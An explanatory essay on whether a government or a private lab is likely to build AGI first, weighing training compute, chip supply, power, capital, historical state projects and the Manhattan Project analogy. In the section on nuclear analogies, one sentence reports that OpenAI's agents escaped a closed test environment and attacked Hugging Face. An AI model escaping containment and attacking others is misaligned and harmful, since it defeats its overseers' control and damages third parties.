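# Would a state-run project be the first to build AGI? Compute, energy and capital as constraints on governments and private labs

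## The question, and what a frontier training run requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and several governments have begun to support the same effort with public money and land. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, come from training runs in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips work together on one calculation for weeks or months. The cost and electricity demand of the largest machines for this work have roughly doubled every year since 2019. Two opposite forecasts about who will build AGI first are based on that growth.

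People who expect a state to build AGI first point to the cost. If the price of the largest machine keeps doubling, within a few years it will exceed what shareholders and lenders are willing to risk on a product that may not sell. A large government can tax and borrow more than any company, and it doesn't need to make a profit. It also has powers that no company can buy, such as granting permits for power stations and transmission lines, clearing land, and making suppliers fill its orders first. On this view, private labs will reach a limit on what they can build, and a government body will take over the final stage, much as the American government did with the atomic bomb.

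People who expect a private lab to be the first to build AGI argue that companies already own most AI computing power. In the dataset assembled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), companies held about 80% of the computing power, up from about 40% in 2019. Investors fund these supercomputers because they expect customers to pay for the models, and each rise in revenue makes the next supercomputer easier to finance. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, described the industry's capital expenditure as approaching $1 trillion a year. Governments budget by the year and buy slowly, while AI chips go out of date fast. On this view, a state that wants AGI would do better to buy it or to regulate the company that has it.

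Companies can plainly pay for AGI if it arrives while the largest machine still costs tens of billions of dollars, but perhaps not if it takes a machine that costs a trillion. Nobody knows how much computing AGI needs, and better training methods keep lowering the amount required for a given level of ability. The usual stand-in for AGI's requirements is those of a frontier training run, which outsiders can at least estimate.

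### AGI, "first" and the degrees of state involvement

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Stricter definitions add physical tasks, or require a system to match the best specialists in every field. A stricter definition will probably take longer to meet, which would also raise the cost. If the recent trend continues, a developer who needs the leading machine two years later will pay about three and a half times as much for it.

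"First" is ambiguous too, because it could mean first to train the model, first to have it recognized as AGI, or first to put it to use. A developer can finish training a model before outsiders know it exists. Testers and rivals may argue for a long time before they agree that it meets the definition. Use begins when whoever holds the model lets staff, customers or soldiers work with it. Months can separate these events, and control of the model can change hands in between.

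The phrase "government project" covers the widest range of all. Four degrees of state involvement are worth keeping apart:

| Degree | Who builds and controls the model | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| State-run | A government body directs the developers and holds the model | Decides how people use it |
| State-directed | Companies build the model | Sets goals and allocates key inputs such as chips, power or credit |
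| State-backed | Companies build and control the model | Helps with money, land, permits or contracts |
| Private lab | A company trains the model and decides on its use | Taxes and regulates the company |

Suppose a company designs, trains and owns a model, and sells access to it. The government has set the company a target date, reserved part of the country's chip supply for it, and ordered the grid operator to connect its data centre ahead of other customers. If the model is the first AGI, people who count only state-run efforts as government projects will say a private company won, while people who also count state-directed efforts will say the government won, because the company would have had neither the chips nor the power without it. If the government had provided only a public loan and a quick permit, the effort would be state-backed rather than state-directed, and only a very loose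 definition of "government project" would include it.

The answer can also depend on when the state takes control. If a ministry seizes a company after it has trained the first AGI but before release, the company trained the system but a state-run body was the first to use it.

On the loose reading, any state help makes a project governmental. Nearly every large data centre needs a permit from some public authority, so the forecast that a state project will build AGI first would come true almost whatever happens. The forecast is interesting in its strong form, in which a government body directs the work and holds the result.

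### From training compute to chips, money and power

Training compute is the total number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. A chip's speed is its rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). No training run keeps all of its chips at full speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because parts fail. The share of the maximum rate that a run achieves is its utilisation. The number of chips follows:

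**chips = FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)**

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 145,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that the field uses as a standard unit of compute. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI training. At 40% utilisation, the average that Pilz and colleagues assume, it delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip therefore completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

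The price and power figures come from Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in the dataset in March 2025, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts (MW), as much as 250,000 American households. That is $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the servers and network and, for power, the cooling. At those ratios, the 145,000 chips cost about $5 billion and draw about 220 MW.

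The dollar figure is rough. Pilz and colleagues think their hardware cost estimates are within a factor of three of the true value 90% of the time. Those estimates exclude the building, which the researchers put at about $10 billion per gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), or about $2 billion more in this example.

The chip count depends heavily on the assumptions. At 25% utilisation it rises to about 230,000. It halves if the developer does all the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, because an H100 then runs about twice as fast. If the same run is spread over nine months, it needs only about 54,000 chips. But Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, roughly because a rival who starts later gets better chips and methods. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend will reach nine months around 2027. After that,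 more training compute has to come from more or faster chips.

Renting the chips would cost far less than buying them. At $2 an hour, Epoch AI's figure for the general price of renting an H100, the example's roughly 350 million chip-hours would cost about $700 million. A renter pays for 100 days of a machine that works for years, while an owner has to raise the $5 billion beforehand. Many governments could afford the rent, but far fewer could find 145,000 suitable chips available in one place, so the state-first argument is about who can have such machines built.

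### How fast the requirement grows

Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to supercomputers that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI at the time. Performance grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6 times a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year and power 2.0 times, even though the machines became about a third more efficient each year. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, and it covers companies less well than governments, which publish more. These gaps affect estimates of each country's or owner's share more than estimates of how fast the largest machines grew, because those machines are hard to hide.

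If the trends hold, the leading machine of June 2030 will have 2 million chips and $200 billion of hardware, and will need 9 GW of power. The hardware figure is Colossus's $7 billion multiplied by 1.9 each year for a little over five years. The building would add about $90 billion. Pilz and colleagues think that the chips and the money are within reach. They estimate that 2 million chips would be between 1% and 27% of a year's output by then, a wide range because chip production is so uncertain. They doubt that one site could get enough power, since 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no industrial site in the world draws that much. They expect companies to spread a training run over several sites instead, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done already. If that works, a company may never need a single enormous site that only a state could clear.

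By mid-2026 the leading machine was well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, Tennessee, using satellite images and company filings. The table compares its estimates with the trend. Computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
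| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| Trend for June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1.1 million | about 440,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Trend for June 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| Trend for June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

Colossus 2 is a year ahead of the trend in computing power. Its 946 MW covers only the computing hardware, while the trend includes cooling and other losses. The total would be about 1.3 GW with Epoch AI's default allowance for sites of this kind. The $35.8 billion is a capital cost, and if it includes the buildings, the hardware alone comes close to the trend for 2027. Epoch AI's own series for the largest single site also suggests faster growth, with the record doubling every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months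 in the older data.

Colossus 2 has about a fifth of the chips and a twentieth of the computing power in the 2030 projection. If all its chips worked on one job at 40% utilisation, it could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 13 days. In practice, the chips are not all used for one job, because SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

Data centers for the next two years are already under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028, slightly above the 2 GW that the trend gives for that year. Beyond 2028, the projection depends on money that nobody has spent yet. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the middle scenario also has a $200 billion cluster in 2030, but the cautious one stops at $30 billion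 after disappointing progress, and the aggressive one reaches $1 trillion. Colossus 2 has roughly reached the cautious figure four years early. The opposing forecasts diverge in the range between the other two figures. A $200 billion cluster would take about a fifth of what the whole industry now invests in a year, a heavy but conceivable expense for one company. A $1 trillion cluster would take all of the industry's annual investment.

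### What is known about the newest models

The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same size as the worked example above. xAI's previous model, Grok-3, was the first in Epoch AI's records to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. This would require about 720,000 H100s for 100 days, which Colossus 2 could supply.

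That last figure is an extrapolation, not an estimate for an actual model. Developers do not always do the largest training run they can afford. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, probably because it wanted to release the model quickly and had found gains that needed less compute in the later stages of training. The leading labs also disclose little about the compute they use. Even for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ "Speculative" and infers it from the probable size of related models.

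Even less public information is available about the compute used to train the models of 2026. Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing gives its compute spending in dollars, but Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company does not break down its gigawatts or its mix of chips, or explain how it divides computing between training, research and customers. Outsiders cannot confidently convert such figures into the FLOP used for one model. Claims that a 2026 model took some multiple of its predecessor's compute deserve some suspicion unless the developer has published the number.

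### Experiments before the final run

The discussion so far covers only the final run, which produces the model a company releases and uses a small part of the computing a lab needs. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI's 2024 computing spending was divided, using figures that OpenAI had shown to investors and journalists had obtained. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from April 2024 to the end of March 2025. This window is one quarter later than the spending period because models come out some time after they are trained. For GPT-4.5, the largest item, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million.

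The final runs cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of research and development spending. The rest went on smaller-scale experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The one-tenth share is approximate, because the investor figures included a projection for the last quarter of 2024 and Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI spread its research costs. Still, it is hard to imagine the true share being as high as half.

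Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the pattern at OpenAI also held at two Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million research and development compute budget and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The final run's share of computation is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments keep chips less busy than a well-prepared final run does.

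Anthropic's more recent accounts are consistent with this picture, but they don't list spending on final training runs separately. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use.

In the worked example, renting the compute for the final training run costs $700 million. If a lab makes one such run a year and divides its research and development compute spending as OpenAI did in 2024, that spending would total about $7 billion a year. A government that budgeted only for the final run would have about a tenth of what it needed.

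Labs run the experiments because a large training run is expensive and risky. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to know its method is right before it commits the money. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked methods its rivals had already worked out. A government could likewise buy the largest cluster in the world and still lack the methods to use it well.

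A state project might save money by copying. A company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by reading what the leaders publish, hiring their staff, or training on the output of their models. Denain and Wu tested this idea against their three companies, which are too few to settle the question. MiniMax's higher share for final training runs is consistent with copying, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose, but Z.ai's share looks much like OpenAI's. Even if copying does save money, it only helps a project that is behind. A state that wanted to reach AGI first would have to pay for its own exploratory experiments once it caught up with the leaders.

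### What money does not buy at once

Even after a parliament approves a budget of $7 billion or $70 billion, a working lab takes time to build, most clearly because leading-edge chips are scarce. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply, at tens of thousands of dollars a chip. Anthropic told investors that its revenue in mid-2026 depended on capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. The 145,000 chips in the worked example equal between 3% and 7% of the H100s that Nvidia made in 2024, depending on the production estimate, and other buyers had already ordered most of those H100s. A new buyer has to wait behind existing customers unless it has the legal power to take priority.

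High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working, is also in short supply. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, attribute material shortages of both memory and processors to the AI boom. Memory's effect on training shows in Denain and Wu's assumption of 15–35% utilisation for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same maximum speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. At 15% utilisation, the example run would need about 390,000 chips.

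Woodward and Rogoyski also estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows two to three and a half times each year, and report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. They conclude that only a handful of states can train models at the leaders' pace. The forecast that a state will build AGI first therefore concerns very few governments.

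A data centre may have to wait for electricity even when the power station next door has energy to sell, because the grid operator must first study the connection and often has to build new lines. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the American grid, ordered all six of the regional operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Some companies have bypassed the grid. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. A government has more direct control over electricity than over any other input, and it can use that control for a private company as easily as for a project of its own.

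Skilled researchers are the last scarce input, and the hardest to measure. Pilz and colleagues note that staff already account for a substantial and rising share of the cost of developing AI. Labs never publish much of what they learn from failed experiments, so that knowledge stays with the people who ran them. A state can hire such people, but those with recent experience of a frontier run work for a few companies, on terms that few civil services could offer. A state could also take control of one of these companies and keep its researchers there.

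## Four earlier state projects: the atomic bomb, Apollo, Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

The Manhattan Project, in which the American government built the first atomic bombs, is the usual precedent for a state-run AGI project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a similar programme to acquire AGI. People also often cite Apollo, which put Americans on the Moon, as proof of what a determined government can do. Two state programmes of the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative, had aims much closer to AGI. Both set out to build intelligent machines and fell short.

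### The bomb and the Moon landing

The Manhattan Project lasted from 1942 to 1946 and cost $2.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The first estimate, for 1942 to 1944, had been $148 million. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* (2026) puts the total at about $36 billion in today's money, almost exactly Epoch AI's cost estimate for Colossus 2, a single site.

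The American economy was far smaller in the 1940s, so the share of GDP is a better measure of the effort. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending. Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that 0.4% of GDP is now about $122 billion a year, roughly an eighth of the AI industry's present capital expenditure.

Much of the money went on industrial plants. Nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work, so the Army paid for two: uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium production at Hanford in Washington State. Both needed a great deal of electricity, and the Army put them within reach of large public hydroelectric dams. Companies did most of the building and ran the plants, with DuPont at Hanford and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman at Oak Ridge. Martinez and Byrne treat this collaboration between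 science, universities, the military and industry as central to the project. The project was still state-run because the Army directed the work and the government owned the bomb.

The government also had powers that no company had. An AAA wartime priority rating made suppliers fill the project's orders first. In February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and his staff tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years later.

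Apollo took longer than the atomic bomb project and cost more than four times as much in constant dollars. Congress decided to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put a man into space, and the first astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. Spending totaled $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years. Contractors again built most of the equipment. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas built the Saturn V rockets, the largest item at $6.4 billion, and Grumman built the lunar modules.

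Apollo took 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, 1966, according to the Congressional Research Service, when the programme received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. Berg and Ho use 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today, but that figure covers all of NASA, and the Congressional Research Service's numbers imply only about 0.6% even for the whole agency. A government that matched Apollo's share of GDP would therefore spend about as much as one that matched the atomic bomb project's share, not twice as much.

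The Congressional Research Service compared the atomic bomb and Apollo projects with federal research on energy technology, which received $118 billion in 2008 dollars between 1974 and 2008. Energy research received about as much as the other two combined, yet most observers consider it less successful. Its funding peaked at only 0.1% of GDP, but the Service attributes the difference mainly to goals and customers. The bomb and Apollo projects each had one concrete goal, and the government was the customer. Energy researchers had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and their results had to appeal to private buyers. By these criteria, AI looks more like energy research than like the bomb project.

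### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers for "knowledge information processing", which would reason over stored facts and rules as well as calculate. It based the project on logic programming, whose best-known language was Prolog. A programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine derives what follows from them. Ordinary computers ran such programs slowly, so the project designed machines in which many processors drew inferences at the same time.

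MITI set up a central institute, ICOT, and Japan's computer makers lent it staff. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the budget at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the workforce at around 100 young engineers. They built five models of parallel inference machine, one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. The computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe, who evaluated the project in 1993, found that it had reached the planned speed of about 150 million logical inferences per second and had an excellent system for writing parallel logic programs.

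ICOT met its hardware target, but hardly anyone had a use for the machines. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that the only applications were demonstrations, and that the language was so far outside the mainstream that computer makers lost interest. Shapiro (1992), an outside evaluator, thought the institute had shown that logic programming was practical but not that it was better. He attributed this partly to the artificial setting, in which ICOT's researchers wrote applications they did not need themselves.

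Meanwhile, ordinary computers got faster and cheaper every year because millions of customers paid for the improvements. Buyers ignored the Fifth Generation machines even when MITI gave the software away, according to Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*. *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned online history from kube-dojo, reports that the project's own language moved to ordinary Unix computers after 1993. Once the language ran on ordinary computers, there was much less reason to build special hardware.

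Not everyone accepts that the project failed. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) judged it "an outstanding success" as research. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that MITI wanted basic research for the international community and never aimed at commercial results. If this is right, the Fifth Generation is weaker evidence about a government that is trying to win a race. It is still a warning about setting targets, because a state can specify a machine's speed in a contract far more easily than its intelligence.

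### Strategic Computing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the American military, used the fear of Japan's project to win extra money from Congress. Its Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, says the intended machine would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human" (quoted in the online article *Strategic Computing Initiative*). DARPA promised the armed forces three applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

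All three depended on expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. DARPA promised 30,000 rules at 12,000 per second, and expected faster computers to make this possible.

The computers arrived, but the expert systems did not scale. The review essay *ARPA and SCI* explains that the number of possible rule combinations became unmanageable, and that engineers could not write down human knowledge fast enough. An early medical system, MYCIN, had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. Rule-based programs also handled raw images and sound badly, and a robotic vehicle needs both.

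DARPA also bet on chips made of gallium arsenide, a faster and more radiation-resistant material than silicon. John Alic reports in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that DARPA chose it because the Pentagon had already given most silicon research to another programme. Commercial silicon chips later reached the hoped-for speeds anyway. The programme's best-known computers, made by Thinking Machines, found little market beyond federal agencies and defence contractors, which took 90% of them, and the company went bankrupt.

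*ARPA and SCI* makes a good case that the state of the technology mattered more to Strategic Computing's failure than the people in charge. Management tried at least eight schemes for organising the programme, and the head of DARPA's computing office cut funding from 1987. But better managers would still have had no method for turning faster computers into general intelligence.

Strategic Computing cost the United States a billion dollars and didn't produce the thinking machine, but it produced much else of value. Alic thinks "failure" is a misleading word for a programme with so many aims. It helped prove that thousands of processors could work together. It also paid for MOSIS, a service that turned researchers' chip designs into working chips within two months for a few hundred dollars. Roland and Shiman credit one of its planning tools, used in the 1991 Gulf War, with saving more than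 the whole programme cost.

### The four projects and AI in 2026

The table compares the four projects with present AI development on five points that affect whether a state can get there first.

| | Atomic bomb | Apollo | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private market | None | None for Moon landings | Large for ordinary computers | Large for chips, small for expert systems | Large |
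| Was the route known? | Physics yes, production uncertain | Mostly | No | No | Partly |
| Could one party monopolise the key input? | Yes, for a few years | Largely, since few could build such rockets | No | No | Partly, through advanced chips |
| Was secrecy possible? | At home, though Soviet spies got in | Not sought | Not sought | Limited | For methods, hardly for sites |
| Who employed the experts? | Government, universities and contractors | NASA and contractors | Computer makers, which lent them | Universities and companies | Mostly private labs |

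The biggest difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that AI has a commercial market. In 1942 no company could have recovered the cost of a bomb by selling it, so a state that wanted one had to pay for it. AI companies can sell each model they build on the way to AGI. The commercial market also contributed to the failure of special-purpose hardware in the 1980s, because commercial chips improved without government planning.

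The route to AGI is less clear than the routes to the atomic bomb and the Moon were, but clearer than those the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing had to their goals. More computing has produced better models for years, which gives a government something definite to buy. The Fifth Generation's designers had no such record. But the physicists of 1942 could at least estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, and no comparable estimate exists for AGI.

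AI most resembles the bomb in how far a government could control the key input. A few firms make the advanced chips, and a government with authority over them could put its own orders first. Keeping chips from everyone else would be harder, since companies in several countries already own large numbers of them. Experts would also be harder to recruit, because most leading AI researchers already work for private labs, whereas Groves drew his physicists from universities in wartime.

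Timing may matter as much as any of this. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* argues that the cost of an advance falls exponentially, taking it from impossible to inevitable. It also argues that the Manhattan Project began just as the bomb became possible. A state can get an advance a few years early by paying more than anyone else would, but in 1983 no realistic sum would have bought machine intelligence. A state would have this advantage with AGI only while AGI was possible but too expensive for a company.

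Differences in spending seriously weaken the comparison. Strategic Computing spent about $100 million a year, roughly 0.002% of American GDP at the time. The atomic bomb project's share was about 200 times as large at its peak. The two failures therefore cannot show that a state would fail in a field with a private market if it spent on the scale of the bomb, which no government has tried with AI.

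### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Talk of a new Manhattan Project is part of a wider habit of comparing AI with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that the comparison is misdirecting AI policy. She finds it useful in one respect, because the head of an AI company can release a dangerous model on his own authority, just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. Company heads answer to investors, so Gibbons wants regulation that covers every developer.

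Gibbons's second objection is that surety, the Pentagon's word for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control, is a much easier task for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. AI companies make money by distributing models quickly and widely, and they can lose control of them even in testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

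In 1939, before the Manhattan Project began, Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, which he later regretted, warning that Germany might be building a bomb. The fear of losing that race was largely mistaken. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that it would take three to four years. Governments can start a project in response to a rival's programme that hardly exists.

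Gibbons mostly discusses how people should control AI once they have it, and only indirectly who builds it first, a question other critics come closer to. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (2026) points out that the government initiated and oversaw the bomb project and understood its science, while private companies started the AI race. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks it is already too late for governments to monopolise the technology. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, sees the difference as one of political economy. He notes that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, but AI development now depends on private finance.

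The best reply is that some uses of the analogy don't depend on AI resembling a bomb in every way. Berg and Ho take little more from it than the share of GDP and the pooling of resources under a government programme, which they use to estimate how large a training run such a programme could afford. Differences in custody or democratic control don't affect that estimate. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses the bomb only to understand why people build things they consider dangerous, and grants that events may turn out differently this time.

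A comment on the LessWrong essay *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* offers a bolder defence, comparing training clusters with uranium enrichment. The commenter argues that each is the hard part of the work and the part that outsiders can monitor, and that the early internet and aviation industries had no equivalent. The comparison has some merit, because the largest clusters are scarce, expensive and visible from space. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, whereas the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. And although a choke point lets a state stop or seize a project, that is not a reason to expect the state to build AGI first.

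People also draw opposite policy conclusions from the same history. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the lesson is to invest in talent and fund research steadily. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors use nuclear deterrence to argue against an AI Manhattan Project, because rivals might sabotage it. Since the analogy can support both racing and a warning against it, it is weak evidence for a forecast.

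### How far four cases go

The success of two of these four projects doesn't show that a state project has even odds, because the sample is far too small and was not random. The bomb and Apollo are famous because they worked. A fair count would include Germany's abandoned bomb effort and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, an American scheme for large energy plants that was closed in 1986. It would also include projects that governments considered but never began.

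The atomic bomb and Apollo show that governments can manage very large technical projects. With a concrete goal and peak spending of about 0.4% of GDP, the United States went from decision to result in three years for the bomb and eight for Apollo. The 1980s programmes suggest that state money and a national goal are not enough when nobody knows the method.

None of the four had a private rival trying to reach the same goal first, so they don't show whether a state would beat one. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral prefers the genome project, which did have such a rival, although she proposes it as a model for public benefit. The company Celera competed with the publicly funded project, and in 2000 the two announced their drafts together.

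## The US government's own AI supercomputers, from Summit to Solstice

In 2019 the US government owned the most powerful AI supercomputer in the world. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 Nvidia chips and hardware worth about $200 million in 2025 dollars. It needed 13 MW of power, more than any other leading AI machine. (Tianhe-2, an older Chinese machine, drew 24 MW, but it was too slow at AI arithmetic to rank among the ten fastest.)

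Government machines stayed near the top for several more years. Pilz and colleagues list China's Sunway OceanLight as the leader in mid-2021 and Frontier, Summit's successor at Oak Ridge, as the leader in 2022 and 2023. Meta had overtaken Frontier by June 2024, and by March 2025 xAI's Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, was then the largest known public machine, with 22% of Colossus's AI performance. It has about 4% of the AI performance of Colossus 2.

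El Capitan came second in the November 2026 Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. It was behind China's LineShine and ahead of two other Department of Energy machines, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). But the Top500 test measures how fast a machine solves equations with 64-bit numbers, which simulations need, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Entry is also voluntary, and companies have little reason to interrupt a machine's paying work to run the test.

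### Who owns the world's AI computing power

Between 2019 and 2025, the private share of known AI computing power doubled to about 80%, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest has mixed ownership. The public share includes universities and governments in every country, so the US government's share is smaller.

The leading public machines became 1.9 times as powerful each year, while the leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful. At those rates, the power of the leading company machines relative to the public ones grows about eightfold over six years.

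Pilz and colleagues had no official register to work from, so they ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" over successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. They added machines from the Top500 and from Epoch AI's records of notable models. They included machines with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The dataset covers about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. Because it misses more company machines than government ones, the true private share is probably above 80%.

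The true public share could be higher than the dataset shows, because the researchers used only public sources and would have missed secret government machines. But for the public share to equal the private one, secret machines would need more than four times the computing power of all the public machines in the dataset. If the dataset covers 20% of world capacity and companies own everything it misses, the multiple rises to about 30. Even one secret machine the size of Colossus would need 300 MW of power and between 4% and 10% of the H100s that Nvidia made in 2024. A secret machine the size of El Capitan is much more plausible, but it would barely change the shares.

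Renting is a more likely gap in the ownership figures, because the dataset counts a cloud company's chips as private even when a government agency trains a model on them. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, has the split between public and private only up to 2025, so the effect of the 2026 building boom is uncertain. Judging by the largest machines, the private share seems to have kept rising.

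### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission, the government's main programme for AI in science, by executive order on 24 November 2025. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but only Congress can fund them. The Department of Energy leads the programme through its national laboratories, with universities and companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Oracle as partners.

Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge of Genesis, wants it to double the productivity of American research within a decade. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reports that he puts the country's research spending at $1 trillion a year, and that the programme's first 297 projects attracted $2.5 billion of computing and technology from partners. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes a $5 billion start on the government's side, which is about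 half a percent of what the AI industry invests in a year. There is also a dispute over how much of the programme's money is new. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes that in November 2026 Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), the order's two main tasks for AI are to train scientific foundation models (large models that researchers adapt to particular problems) on federal data and to create agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The programme's stated aims do not include a general-purpose frontier model, but the Department has promised "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science", which could include something more general. It has also begun to call the work "Super Intelligence".

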